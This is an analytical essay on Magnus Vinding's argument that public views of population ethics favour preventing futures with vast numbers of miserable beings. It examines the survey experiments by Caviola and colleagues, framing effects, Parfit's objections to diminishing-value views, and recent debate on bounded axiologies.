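# Magnus Vinding's argument that popular views of population ethics favour preventing the worst futures

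## What Vinding argues, and the ideas the argument needs

Population ethics is the study of how to judge outcomes or choices that differ in who exists and how many exist. Its questions come up whenever a decision affects the size of a future population, such as whether to have a child, how a government should respond to population growth, or how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit set the terms of the modern debate in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and most of the writing since then has been about what rival theories imply. There has been much less research on what ordinary people think. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) could find almost no earlier psychological research on the subject when they reported nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions*.

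Magnus Vinding took those experiments as the starting point for a political argument. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann in 2020 and, according to his *About* page, left it in 2026 to do independent research. His book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) defends views that give priority to reducing suffering. On 11 December 2022 he published a short essay on the Center's website, *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. He argues that the general public's views of population ethics, on average, imply a priority on preventing futures that contain large numbers of miserable beings.

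### The basic concepts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse than others. It leaves open what anyone should do about them. Someone can think that a world where one person dies is better than a world where five die, and still refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Caviola and colleagues wanted participants to judge which populations are better, regardless of whether they would be willing to bring them about.

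In their opening example, a world contains 1 billion happy people and 1.5 billion unhappy people. Forty years later, it contains 3 billion happy people and 2 billion unhappy people. The total view is the axiology on which an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it. If every happy life counts as +1 and every unhappy life as −1, the world has gone from −0.5 billion to +1 billion. So on the total view the world has improved, although half a billion more people are now unhappy.

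The weak asymmetry is the view that happiness has positive value, but suffering of equal intensity counts for more. If each unhappy life counts *w* times as much as a happy life of equal intensity, the value of a world with *H* happy and *S* unhappy people is *H* − *wS*. The total view sets *w* at 1, and the weak asymmetry sets it above 1. In the example, the value of the world changes by 2 − 0.5*w* billion, so the world improves if *w* is below 4 and gets worse if *w* is above 4. If *w* is 3, the world's value is negative at both dates but rises from −3.5 billion to −3 billion. Two people who accept the weak asymmetry can therefore disagree about whether the world has improved, because the view doesn't specify how far above 1 *w* is.

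The procreation asymmetry is the separate view that, apart from effects on others, adding a miserable life is bad while adding a happy life is neutral. On this view, a couple makes the outcome worse by having a child whose life would be full of suffering. If the child's life would be happy, having the child can make the outcome better or worse only through its effects on the parents and everyone else. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the second half of the asymmetry is that we are "neutral about making happy people".

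A person can consistently accept the weak asymmetry and reject the procreation asymmetry. Suppose a new happy life counts as +1 and a new miserable life as −3. Misery then weighs more than happiness, which is the weak asymmetry, but a new happy life still makes the world better, which is incompatible with the procreation asymmetry. With these numbers, four happy lives more than make up for one miserable life, whereas under the procreation asymmetry even ten billion happy lives would do nothing to offset it.

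Caviola and colleagues found roughly this combination. Their participants judged it good to create new happy people, but also required more happy than unhappy people before they would call a population good overall. The popular view in Vinding's title therefore differs from the procreation asymmetry, and somewhat from Vinding's own view. In an essay collected in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2023), he describes giving up classical utilitarianism, which had led him to think that the absence of sentient life was tragic, and coming to see nothing tragic in the failure to create a happy being. His argument from public opinion is interesting largely because it starts from milder premises than he accepts himself. If it works, people who don't accept suffering-focused ethics still have reason to share some of its priorities.

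The term "s-risk", short for "suffering risk", is common in this literature. The EA Forum's *S-risk* entry defines it as a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. One example is the possibility, however unlikely, that a civilisation settles many planets and fills them with trillions of miserable beings. Vinding doesn't use the term in the essay. He writes of "worst-case outcomes", meaning futures with a very large number of miserable beings, whether the population is about the size of Earth's or astronomical. Ten billion people in misery would be a worst-case outcome in his sense, but it falls well short of what most writers mean by an s-risk.

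### The argument step by step

Vinding doesn't number his steps. The essay divides fairly naturally into five:

1. Caviola and colleagues asked Americans to compare pairs of imaginary civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. As the numbers grew, the average preference for the larger happy civilisation faded and finally reversed, while the preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation became stronger.
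2. People on average therefore consider it more valuable to prevent a very large unhappy population than to ensure a very large happy one.
3. The pattern probably holds, and may well become stronger, for the far larger populations that space colonisation could make possible.
4. Some academic philosophers have explored views of the same shape, on which each further happy life adds less value than the one before while each further miserable life is as bad as the last.
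5. If political institutions represented these preferences, they would make it a priority to prevent futures with large miserable populations.

Caviola and colleagues call the pattern in the first step asymmetric scope sensitivity. It lets Vinding say that the gap widens with scale, which the weak asymmetry alone would not. If misery has a fixed weight of 3, preventing ten billion miserable lives is worth more than creating ten billion equally happy ones, which already gives Vinding a version of step 2. But it is worth less than creating forty billion happy lives, so someone who expected a large enough happy future would still put creating it first. That objection gets weaker if additional happy lives count for less and less as a population grows, and it fails if they stop counting altogether.

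The inference from step 1 to step 2 holds up well for the largest pair of populations, one billion against ten billion. Participants on average preferred the smaller happy civilisation, so they saw no positive value in the extra nine billion happy people, but they did see value in avoiding nine billion extra unhappy people. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on treating a point on one rating scale as equal to a point on the other. That would have been a fair worry if participants had preferred the larger happy civilisation.

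However, the participants always rated a larger happy civilisation against a smaller one, never against an empty planet. Someone may think that a billion happy people is plenty and still care enormously that the billion should exist. Vinding's phrase for what people value less, "to ensure the existence of a very large happy population", can mean either making a happy civilisation larger or making sure that there is one at all. The ratings bear directly on the first meaning but give little evidence about the second, which is the one that matters when the alternative is extinction.

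Vinding presents step 3 as an extrapolation. No study he cites asked about populations on an astronomical scale, such as one trillion against ten trillion, and he says it would be great to have studies that did. He expects the asymmetry to persist because of the trend across the population sizes that Caviola and colleagues tested. He adds that even if the preference for smaller unhappy populations stopped growing beyond ten billion, people would already rank prevention higher at the scale of the Earth. That seems right, so the comparative claim in step 2 can hold even if step 3 fails. But the argument would then be about populations of ordinary planetary size, and it would be much less useful to someone whose concern is s-risks.

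Step 4 supports the argument but is not one of its premises. Vinding mainly has in mind Thomas Hurka and Derek Parfit, who he says explored such views and endorsed them only to some degree. Their work doesn't show what the public thinks, but it makes the survey pattern harder to dismiss as confusion about large numbers, because it shows that similar views have been thought worth defending. Vinding illustrates the shape shared by the survey pattern and these views with two graphs that compare the disvalue of unhappy lives with the value of happy ones. The asymmetry is fairly weak at the scale of the Earth and strong at an astronomical scale.

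He also draws evidence from three surveys that did not vary population size in this way. Respondents said what a future civilisation should strive for, whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years, and how many happy people per unhappy person would justify creating a new world. The first survey, on superintelligence, was run by the Future of Life Institute in 2017 and is the essay's only connection to artificial intelligence. Vinding does not argue from the risks of advanced AI.

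### Two conclusions of different strength

Vinding states two versions of his conclusion. The strong version, in the essay's title and in step 5, is that representative institutions would make preventing worst-case outcomes a priority. The weaker version, which he introduces with "at the very least", is that they would give preventing these outcomes a stronger priority than creating a very large happy population.

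The weaker version compares two goals with each other. The stronger version ranks one of them high among everything a government might do, which needs more evidence. Consider a voter who would give fifty units of public effort to hospitals, thirty to schools, three to preventing a vast miserable population in the distant future and one to creating a vast happy one. The weaker version is true of this voter, who gives prevention three times as much effort as creation, but it would be odd to call prevention one of their priorities. The experiment behind step 1 only compared populations with each other, so it can support the weaker version but can't by itself establish the stronger one. How high prevention should rank also depends on how likely these futures are and whether anyone can do much about them, and Vinding estimates neither in the essay.

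A smaller problem is in the wording. The findings in step 1 concern average preferences, and Vinding mostly says so, but near the end he writes that "most people" seem to rank preventing worst-case outcomes well above creating a huge happy population. The difference matters for an argument about democratic institutions, because an average can lean one way when a minority feels strongly and the majority is close to indifferent.

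Vinding states that his claim is descriptive and concerns what democratic institutions would do if they were representative. He denies that being democratic makes a priority right. He looks into the matter because many people live in more or less representative democracies, so it is worth knowing what those systems imply by their own stated ideals. He also concedes that worries about overpopulation may have influenced some of the answers in the main study, even though the researchers told participants that overpopulation and resource depletion would not be an issue.

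Vinding thinks people who already want to prevent worst-case outcomes may have good reason to pursue that goal through politics, because it is "by no means a fringe priority" and plausibly has more democratic legitimacy and support than creating a very large happy population. He considers this especially true where efforts to create such a population would use up resources that could have prevented worst-case outcomes or relieved intense suffering among people alive now.

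### Publication and reception

Vinding thanks Tobias Baumann and David Althaus for comments on the essay. Althaus is also the second author of the study that step 1 relies on. Vinding reprinted the essay as the last of the 34 in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, in the part on practical issues.

Vinding's essay does not seem to have had its own discussion on the EA Forum, the main online forum of the effective altruism movement, where he often posts. Neither his list of Forum posts nor the list under the Forum's *Suffering-focused ethics* tag has a separate entry for it. He posted links to his recent essays there on 28 September 2022, but that post received no comments and does not include this essay, which came out more than ten weeks later. By contrast, his critique of William MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", posted on 23 August 2022, drew more than a hundred comments.

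## What the surveys found about happy and unhappy populations

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Vinding relies mainly on one of them, which shows the pattern he needs. Several of the others fit his argument poorly, and participants' answers depended a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

### The population-size experiment

Caviola and colleagues recruited 868 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 79 who failed their checks. Of the rest, 402 read about happy civilisations and 387 about unhappy ones. Each participant compared 1,000 people with 10,000, 1 million with 10 million, and 1 billion with 10 billion, in random order. The two civilisations in a pair differed only in size, and everyone in them was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants answered the question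 "If only one civilization could come into existence, which would you prefer?" on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. Afterwards they rated the same three pairs again, this time with inhabitants whose lives were exactly neutral.

| Inhabitants | Smallest pair (thousands) | Middle pair (millions) | Largest pair (billions) |
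|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |

In the smallest pair, the two preferences were about equally strong. The happy mean was 1.12 points above the midpoint and the unhappy mean was 0.96 below it. In the largest pair, the happy mean was 0.29 below the midpoint and the unhappy mean was 1.68 below. The happy ratings fell about twice as far as the unhappy ones, so most of the widening gap comes from weaker support for more happy people, and the rest from stronger concern about more unhappy people.

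The reversal for happy populations is statistically significant (p = .004) but small. The mean of 3.71 is about a seventh of a standard deviation below the midpoint, and answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.99). If 57% of participants had answered 2 and the other 43% had answered 6, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same, but nobody would hold the average view. The published means don't show how the answers were distributed, but anyone can check this in the public raw data.

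A reviewer raised this problem about the whole paper. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained two evaluations of it. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Evaluator 2 and colleagues, 2025) describes one as very positive and the other as moderately favourable. In extracts published by David Reinstein of The Unjournal, the second, anonymous evaluator calls it a statistical fallacy to report an average of differing moral positions as what "people believe". That criticism seems right, and it matters more for the happy ratings, which are close to the midpoint, than for the unhappy ones, which are further from it.

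Participants also typed in an ideal population size. The median for the happy civilisation is given as 1.5 million in the paper's results section but 1 million in its discussion section. Either figure is the population of a single large city. For the unhappy civilisation the median was 100, although one would expect zero. Caviola and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that participants may have valued humanity's continued existence for its own sake. Perhaps some assumed that the civilisation had to exist and picked a small number. Either median would be hard to defend as a considered view about how many people there should be.

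### Is it happiness and misery, or just size?

People might dislike the idea of a population of ten billion because they imagine it as crowded. Caviola and colleagues therefore told participants that the civilisations would have no overpopulation, resource depletion or environmental degradation, would last for millions of years, and would have several Earth-like planets available. Participants had to accept these assumptions before starting, and the researchers asked again afterwards and excluded people who hadn't kept to them. Several participants still wrote in their comments that very large civilisations might become overcrowded.

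The mean rating of neutral civilisations fell from 4.65 to 3.48 as their populations grew, even though no happiness or misery was at stake. Participants therefore seem to have had a general preference for civilisations that are not too large, whatever the reason. Caviola and colleagues controlled for this preference and found that people still cared more about the size of unhappy populations than about the size of happy ones. However, they averaged over the three pairs, so their test doesn't show whether the asymmetry still *grows* with population size.

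A rough calculation from the surveys' mean ratings suggests that misery made more difference than happiness at every population size, but that both effects shrank as the populations grew. Happiness raised the rating above the neutral one by 0.47 points in the smallest pair, 0.35 in the middle pair and 0.23 in the largest, while misery lowered it by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16. This is a problem for Vinding's extrapolation to astronomical populations, because he bases it on the trend towards ever stronger preferences for the smaller unhappy population.

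The calculation is crude, because the unhappy ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, with little room to fall, and everyone rated the neutral pairs after the others. If the effects are compared as ratios rather than differences, misery's effect rises from about 3.4 times that of happiness to about 5 times.

Another experiment in the paper supports Vinding's argument better. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare 1,000 extremely happy or extremely miserable people with a larger population at half that intensity, which had 100,000, 1 million or 1 billion members. Participants became more averse to the larger unhappy population each time it grew, but increasing the happy population from a million to a billion made no significant difference. A general dislike of large populations doesn't explain this, because it would also have made the billion happy people less attractive.

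A 2017 survey by the economist Dean Spears, described by Caviola and colleagues, also provides some independent support. Spears asked respondents to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. When the lives were excellent, only 46% preferred the larger one, and when they were merely good, 35% did. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing numbers above ten billion, but "many more" could mean eleven billion or a quadrillion, and some of Spears's respondents also mentioned overpopulation.

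### Adding one person, and adding a thousand

The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about a single extra person. In their study, 157 participants imagined adding one person, at either +100 or −100 on a happiness scale, to a world of one million people with neutral lives. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The mean rating was 1.06 points above the midpoint for the happy person and 0.92 points below it for the unhappy person, and the difference between these distances was not statistically significant.

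A follow-up with 369 participants compared adding one person to an empty world with adding one to a world that already contained ten billion neutral people. In the empty world, participants judged that a happy person made the world better by 1.64 points and an unhappy person made it worse by 1.62. In the populated world, the figures were 0.74 and 0.86. The empty world is a useful case because a person living there alone can't be good or bad for anybody else. It is also the closest these experiments come to testing whether people think there should be any happy people at all.

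The drop from 1.62 to 0.86 conflicts with the result of the population-size experiment. Participants thought adding one miserable person was less bad when the world already held ten billion people, even though none of them was miserable. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants were partly judging average welfare, which one person determines completely in an otherwise empty world but barely affects in a world of ten billion.

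Judging populations by their average happiness led to a more serious problem in an experiment with 482 participants. Those in the unhappy condition compared 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with 2,000 people, of whom 1,000 were at −100 and 1,000 at −90. On average, they preferred the larger population. Its average is slightly better, but it contains nearly twice as much suffering, and participants had already accepted that lives at these levels are not worth living. The preference was weaker among participants told to reflect carefully, but they still leaned the same way. Yet when asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people is good if they are less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad.

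Vinding doesn't discuss this result in the essay, but it limits what he can infer from the population-size experiment, where everyone in both civilisations was equally miserable. Real futures would contain many degrees of misery, and when the degree varies, people don't reliably favour the future with fewer miserable beings.

A 2019 survey by Spears suggests that few people hold the procreation asymmetry in its strict form. Respondents considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's possible suffering and possible happiness were both morally relevant, while 15% thought only the suffering was. Spears did not ask how much each should count, so many of the 75% may still have given suffering more weight.

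### Trade ratios and how wording moves them

Three other experiments concerned the trade ratio, the number of happy people needed for each unhappy person before a population counts as good overall. Caviola and colleagues asked what percentage of people would have to be happy for a world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. When they compared happiness to falling in love and unhappiness to being tortured, the mean answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

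Torture may well be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers asked another 278 participants about mild experiences and told them that the good and bad ones were exactly equal in intensity. The mean answer for populations fell to 62%, or about 1.6 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%, which weighs happiness and suffering about equally, as the total view does.

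Even the 62% may not show an asymmetry. Stijn Bruers, the first Unjournal evaluator, points out that the researchers only asked when a world becomes overall *positive*. Someone who wants a clear majority before judging either way might require 62% happy people to call a world good and 62% unhappy people to call it bad. That person weighs happiness and suffering equally, but would look suffering-focused in these experiments. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that the paper leaves one possible explanation for its apparently contradictory results unaddressed, and this appears to be the one he means. A survey could test it by asking both when a world becomes positive overall and when it becomes negative. His objection does not affect the population-size experiment, because participants did not have to call a world good or bad overall.

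The intensity of the experiences made surprisingly little difference. In an experiment with 356 participants, Caviola and colleagues varied whether people in the population were mildly or extremely happy or unhappy, on a scale from −100 to +100. The last column below shows the break-even point under the total view if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Mean percentage required to be happy | Break-even on the total view |
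|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |

Taken literally, the answers in the third row imply far less weight on suffering than the total view gives it, and those in the fourth imply more than a hundred times as much. No fixed weight on suffering fits both. Participants probably started from a comfortable majority of happy people and adjusted it a little for intensity.

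David Althaus, the study's second author, discussed these figures in an EA Forum comment on Vinding's critique of MacAskill. He said that the effect of framing had surprised him more than anything else in the project, and warned against drawing strong inferences from any single study of this kind. The median trade ratio was 3 or 4 to 1 with the default wording and 8.5 to 1 with a "multiplier" wording, which he thought should make no philosophical difference. Changing the wording affected the ratio considerably more than changing the experiences from mild to extreme.

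The largest jump came in a pilot study with 172 participants, which Vinding cites as further support. Participants gave the number of happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 unhappy people, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. But this question differs from the default one in three ways: participants gave a number instead of a percentage, considered a new world, and would be responsible for creating it. Caviola and colleagues report that people generally demanded higher ratios when asked about pushing a button than when asked only about a population's value. And since the world contained just 10 unhappy people, we can infer very little from the answers about populations in the billions. Vinding thinks the ratio might be even higher with larger numbers, which is possible but untested.

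In another pilot, 101 participants rated creating a happy person at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, barely better than neutral, and creating an unhappy person at 1.4, close to the worst possible score. Althaus attributed this asymmetry mostly to the wording, which involved a magical machine and a button, so the result is weaker evidence of public support for the procreation asymmetry than the scores alone suggest. The gap was smaller when the question was about preventing a person's creation. Preventing an unhappy person scored 5.5 and preventing a happy person 3.1, which are 1.5 and 0.9 points from neutral. These figures are more relevant to Vinding's conclusion, which is about prevention, and they support a moderate asymmetry.

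### Opposite summaries of the same paper

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that the study's participants were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. Vinding replied in an August 2022 critique that this summary was accurate for one question but left out most of the evidence. He cited the trade ratios, the population-size experiment and the 100 to 1 pilot, and concluded that people on average endorse significant asymmetries.

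In his December essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding writes that the sub-studies generally found a weak asymmetry, but he doesn't mention that it disappeared when participants considered adding one person.

Vinding has the stronger argument about which experiment matters for very large futures, because only the population-size experiment compares billions of happy or unhappy people with each other. MacAskill also relies on a null result, and the anonymous evaluator was worried about underpowered null results in the paper. Caviola and colleagues did not preregister the one-person experiments or base their sample sizes on precise power calculations. Still, the happy and unhappy effects in those experiments differed by only 0.02 points in the empty world and 0.12 in the full one, so a large asymmetry is unlikely.

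Bruers took the paper's main result to be that people reject the procreation asymmetry. He drew a third lesson from it, that it loosely suggested a priority on reducing existential risk, because extinction would prevent a great many happy lives. He had only weak confidence in the result, since he expects people's views to change with the options they are given. Caviola and colleagues lean in a similar direction. They think many people, especially after reflection, may support a broadly totalist position, on which vast numbers of happy people would be extremely desirable and vast numbers of unhappy people extremely undesirable, but they add that it is too early to draw practical implications.

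### The supporting surveys

Vinding's other two surveys are weaker evidence. The respondents to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* were the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied a book on AI by the physicist Max Tegmark. People who seek out such a survey are unlikely to resemble the general public, however many respond. According to Vinding, about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" first among the aims of a future civilisation, making it the most popular choice. But the question didn't involve population sizes, so a respondent could have been thinking of poverty and disease on Earth.

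In November 2015, Brian Tomasik asked 99 people on Mechanical Turk whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering from being burned in exchange for extra years of happy life. About 45% said that no number of years would be enough. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, even if the respondents were otherwise representative. The question was also about a trade-off within one person's life, but Caviola and colleagues found that people gave nearly the same trade ratios for single lives as for populations, so the answers may carry over to some extent. In Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, Tomasik calls the survey a quick initial test whose conclusions need replication with many different wordings.

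### Replications and larger numbers

Reinstein looked for follow-up work through citation searches and AI research tools and found none. Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) ran a related experiment with 543 participants in *Concrete Over Abstract*. They studied how people handle conflicts between general principles of population ethics and judgements about particular cases, not whether the population-size result holds up.

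Cross-cultural evidence is also missing, since all the participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments were American. Reinstein calls for surveys in a range of countries. The anonymous evaluator suggests repeating one of the one-person experiments globally to see whether people's willingness to add a neutral life depends on local living conditions.

Nobody appears to have surveyed people about populations on an astronomical scale. A study comparing one trillion people with ten trillion would be cheap to run, and it should include neutral civilisations at every size. Otherwise, a stronger preference for the smaller unhappy population could just reflect a stronger preference for smaller populations in general.

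## Whether happy lives lose value in large numbers while miserable lives do not

Vinding likens the survey pattern to theories of value on which happy lives lose value as their number grows, while miserable lives stay equally bad. If such a theory is defensible, people who gave those answers may have been expressing a reasonable view, but if it has consequences that almost nobody could accept, their answers are weaker evidence of what they would want after thinking it through.

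### Where the view comes from

Vinding combines ideas from Hurka and Parfit to form this view in a footnote to his Center for Reducing Suffering essay. Hurka argued in 1983 that each additional happy life plausibly adds less value, and Vinding reads a 2010 paper of Hurka's as sympathetic to the idea that the badness of suffering diminishes less strongly or not at all. Parfit held that the badness of suffering doesn't diminish. He saw some appeal in the idea that happiness has diminishing value, but rejected it because of its implications. Vinding cites section 6.2 of his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* for the claim that the asymmetry can become extremely strong on astronomical scales.

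Hurka's 1983 proposal doesn't by itself treat happy and miserable lives differently. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* gives its simplest version, in which a population's value is its average well-being multiplied by a function of its size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. If the average is negative, the same ceiling limits how bad things can get, so ten trillion people in agony would be scarcely worse than one trillion. Vinding's version requires the further assumption that the ceiling applies only to good populations.

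The public's average answers don't quite fit the view either. If each extra happy life adds less value than the last, but always some, then ten billion happy people are at least slightly better than one billion. Participants leaned towards the one billion, which, taken literally, means the extra happy lives had negative value. Vinding says only that people's preferences resemble these views, and a general preference for smaller populations could explain the reversal, since ratings of neutral civilisations also fell. But that preference may also explain part of the decline before the reversal, which is the evidence for diminishing value.

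### A worked model

Suppose, for illustration, that *n* billion happy lives are worth 10(1 − e^(−*n*/10)) and *n* billion miserable lives are worth −*n*. As *n* grows, the total value of the happy lives approaches 10, while the total for the miserable lives falls indefinitely. The limit of 10 and the rate of approach are arbitrary.

| Population (billions) | Value if all are happy | Value if all are miserable | Size of the second relative to the first |
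|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | −10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −1,000 | 100 |

The first happy lives count for almost exactly as much as the first miserable ones, which fits the symmetric answers people gave about adding one person to an empty world. The asymmetry is still mild at roughly the Earth's population, but it reaches a hundred to one at a trillion people and continues to grow in proportion to the population.

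We also need probabilities to turn these values into a priority. Cutting the chance of the miserable trillion by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.1. Raising the chance of the happy trillion by a full percentage point is worth 0.01 × 10, which is also 0.1. So preventing the miserable future is the better use of effort unless the same effort would change the happy future's probability by more than a hundred times as much.

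That could easily happen. If the miserable future had only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, eliminating that chance would be worth 0.001, and raising the chance of the happy future by 0.01 percentage points would do just as much good. The surveys did not measure these probabilities or how far anyone could change them.

### Parfit's reasons for giving the view up

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered the view while trying to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough small amounts of happiness can add up to any total. One remedy is to limit the value that numbers alone can contribute in any period. If successive lives are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their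 total value never exceeds 2. Parfit thought most people who accept such a limit would say that a world of several billion has in effect already reached it. The survey participants stopped wanting more happy people at roughly that population size.

"Variable-value" views, as Hurka named them, may not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion very well. Dean Spears and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson tested this in a paper collected in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). They assumed that adding very well-off people doesn't make a population worse, and that humanity's future will be long and prosperous. They found that these views then still rank many particular populations with barely worthwhile lives above populations with excellent ones. Vinding doesn't argue from the Repugnant Conclusion, but avoiding it was a large part of the reason for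 taking these views seriously.

Parfit refused to put a similar limit on suffering. He imagined one hell in which ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The second is surely worse, although each person in it is slightly better off. If extra suffering mattered less and less, then beyond some point it would hardly matter if more people had to endure extreme agony, and he found that much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. (Survey participants didn't reliably share this judgement. They preferred a larger miserable population when its average was slightly better.)

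On this view, the combined value of happy lives has a limit, but the combined disvalue of miserable lives does not. Parfit then asked what happens as a population grows if nearly everyone flourishes and a tiny, fixed proportion are miserable. In the worked model, 1,000 billion happy people and 1 billion miserable people have a total value of 10 − 1, or +9. With 1,000,000 billion happy people and 1,000 billion miserable people, the total is 10 − 1,000, or −990. The smaller population is therefore very good and the larger one terrible, even though the proportions and the quality of the lives are the same.

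The same result eventually follows even if the total value of happy lives has no ceiling, as long as the value of each extra happy life approaches zero and a fixed share of new lives are miserable. For example, if successive happy lives were worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total value would grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of miserable people.

The Absurd Conclusion itself concerns when people live, which matters because the limit applies to each period separately. Suppose the same 1,000,000 billion happy people and 1,000 billion miserable ones are spread evenly over a thousand centuries. Each century is then worth +9, and the whole history is worth +9,000. If they all live in one century instead, the total is −990, even though the lives are the same in number and quality. Parfit wrote that he could not believe this, and he rejected the asymmetry. Since he couldn't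 accept a limit on the badness of suffering, he gave up the limit on the value of happy lives.

Parfit still held this position three decades later. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) argued that we can't plausibly apply diminishing value to bad lives or restrict it to good ones. He preferred a view on which good lives never lose value in large numbers, but no number of mediocre lives could be better than enough excellent ones. That view gives no reason to think the gap between happiness and misery widens as the number of lives grows.

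### What a defender can say

The easiest fix is to apply the limit to the whole of history instead of to each century. Timing then makes no difference, and the Absurd Conclusion disappears. But the value is −990 whether the people live in the same century or in different ones. People who have already lived would count towards the limit, so any future happy life would add less value.

The answer of −990 may not be wrong. The second population contains a trillion people whose lives are miserable, which is easy to overlook when they are described as one in a thousand. In his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings. He calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem, and thinks it matters in practice because we should expect a very large civilisation to contain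 a great deal of extreme suffering. Someone who thinks no amount of good could outweigh it will regard the change from +9 to −990 as roughly what a good theory should produce. They may still find it odd that the smaller population, with a billion miserable people, was counted as good.

Knutsson (2024), in an essay on the state of population ethics, defends a position that would answer the Absurd Conclusion, though he doesn't present it as an answer. He holds that no population could be better than an empty one and that happiness can never counterbalance other people's misery. He speaks favourably of Clark Wolf's theory, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. On this view, both of Parfit's populations are worse than an empty one, and when people live makes no difference.

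That answer would weaken Vinding's essay, though, because the essay relies on popular views. Survey participants thought that creating happy people was good, and that enough of them could make a world good overall despite some misery. An axiology on which both claims are false may be correct, but it isn't the popular one. The version with a limit on the whole of history stays closer to public opinion, and Parfit's argument seems to me a serious objection to that version, but not a refutation.

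### Bounded views and the 2025 exchange

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it would be to reach a future close to the best one possible. The answer depends partly on whether value is bounded, meaning that no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value. Bounded views differ in how they combine good and bad things.

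The worked model applies its ceiling only to good things and then subtracts the bad, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls separate aggregation. Such a view is extremely sensitive to small amounts of misery. Suppose that a utopia around a single star gets halfway to the ceiling, and that bad things count as heavily as good ones. A civilisation spread over all 10^22 stars within reach could then lose half of the achievable value by devoting one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things, since that share amounts to a whole star system. If there is no limit on how bad misery can be, an even smaller share would be enough. In Parfit's own example, one person in every ten billion is miserable. In the worked model, that population becomes bad overall at 10^20 people, or one person for every hundred of those stars.

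The alternative, joint aggregation, subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the ceiling to what is left. Parfit's reversal then disappears, because 1,000,000 billion happy people minus 1,000 billion miserable ones leaves a large positive balance, worth almost exactly 10. But joint aggregation has a "scale-tipping" problem. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one utopia around one star changes the future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

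Moorhouse and MacAskill think that perhaps the least implausible bounded view is the kind Vinding describes, which adds up goods and bads separately and limits how much the goods can count in total, but not the bads. They don't endorse it, and their main point about it is that it makes a near-best future very hard to reach. They reject a limit on the bads for much the same reason as Parfit, which is that in a world already close to the limit, it could be right to add any amount of further suffering for a little happiness.

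The population-size experiment can't show whether the public favours joint or separate aggregation, because everyone in each civilisation was equally happy or equally miserable, and the two kinds disagree only about mixed populations. Participants in the trade-ratio experiments did judge mixed populations, and they named a percentage of happy people that would make a world good. This fits joint aggregation better, since under separate aggregation any percentage below 100 stops being enough once the population is large enough. If the public does aggregate jointly, a trillion miserable people would make a future only slightly worse if it also had enough happy people, and Vinding's priority would cover only futures in which misery predominates.

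MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, summarised the essay on the EA Forum, where finm is Moorhouse's username. A commenter, OscarD, proposed multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population size, but keeping the function linear when the average is negative. This is Hurka's simplest formula with the asymmetry added. It avoids scale-tipping, because one more happy galaxy barely changes the average or the size of an already vast population. MacAskill agreed that this was neat and raised three problems:

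- The view is linear in practice unless it counts only the difference that humanity makes.
- It violates separability.
- It probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

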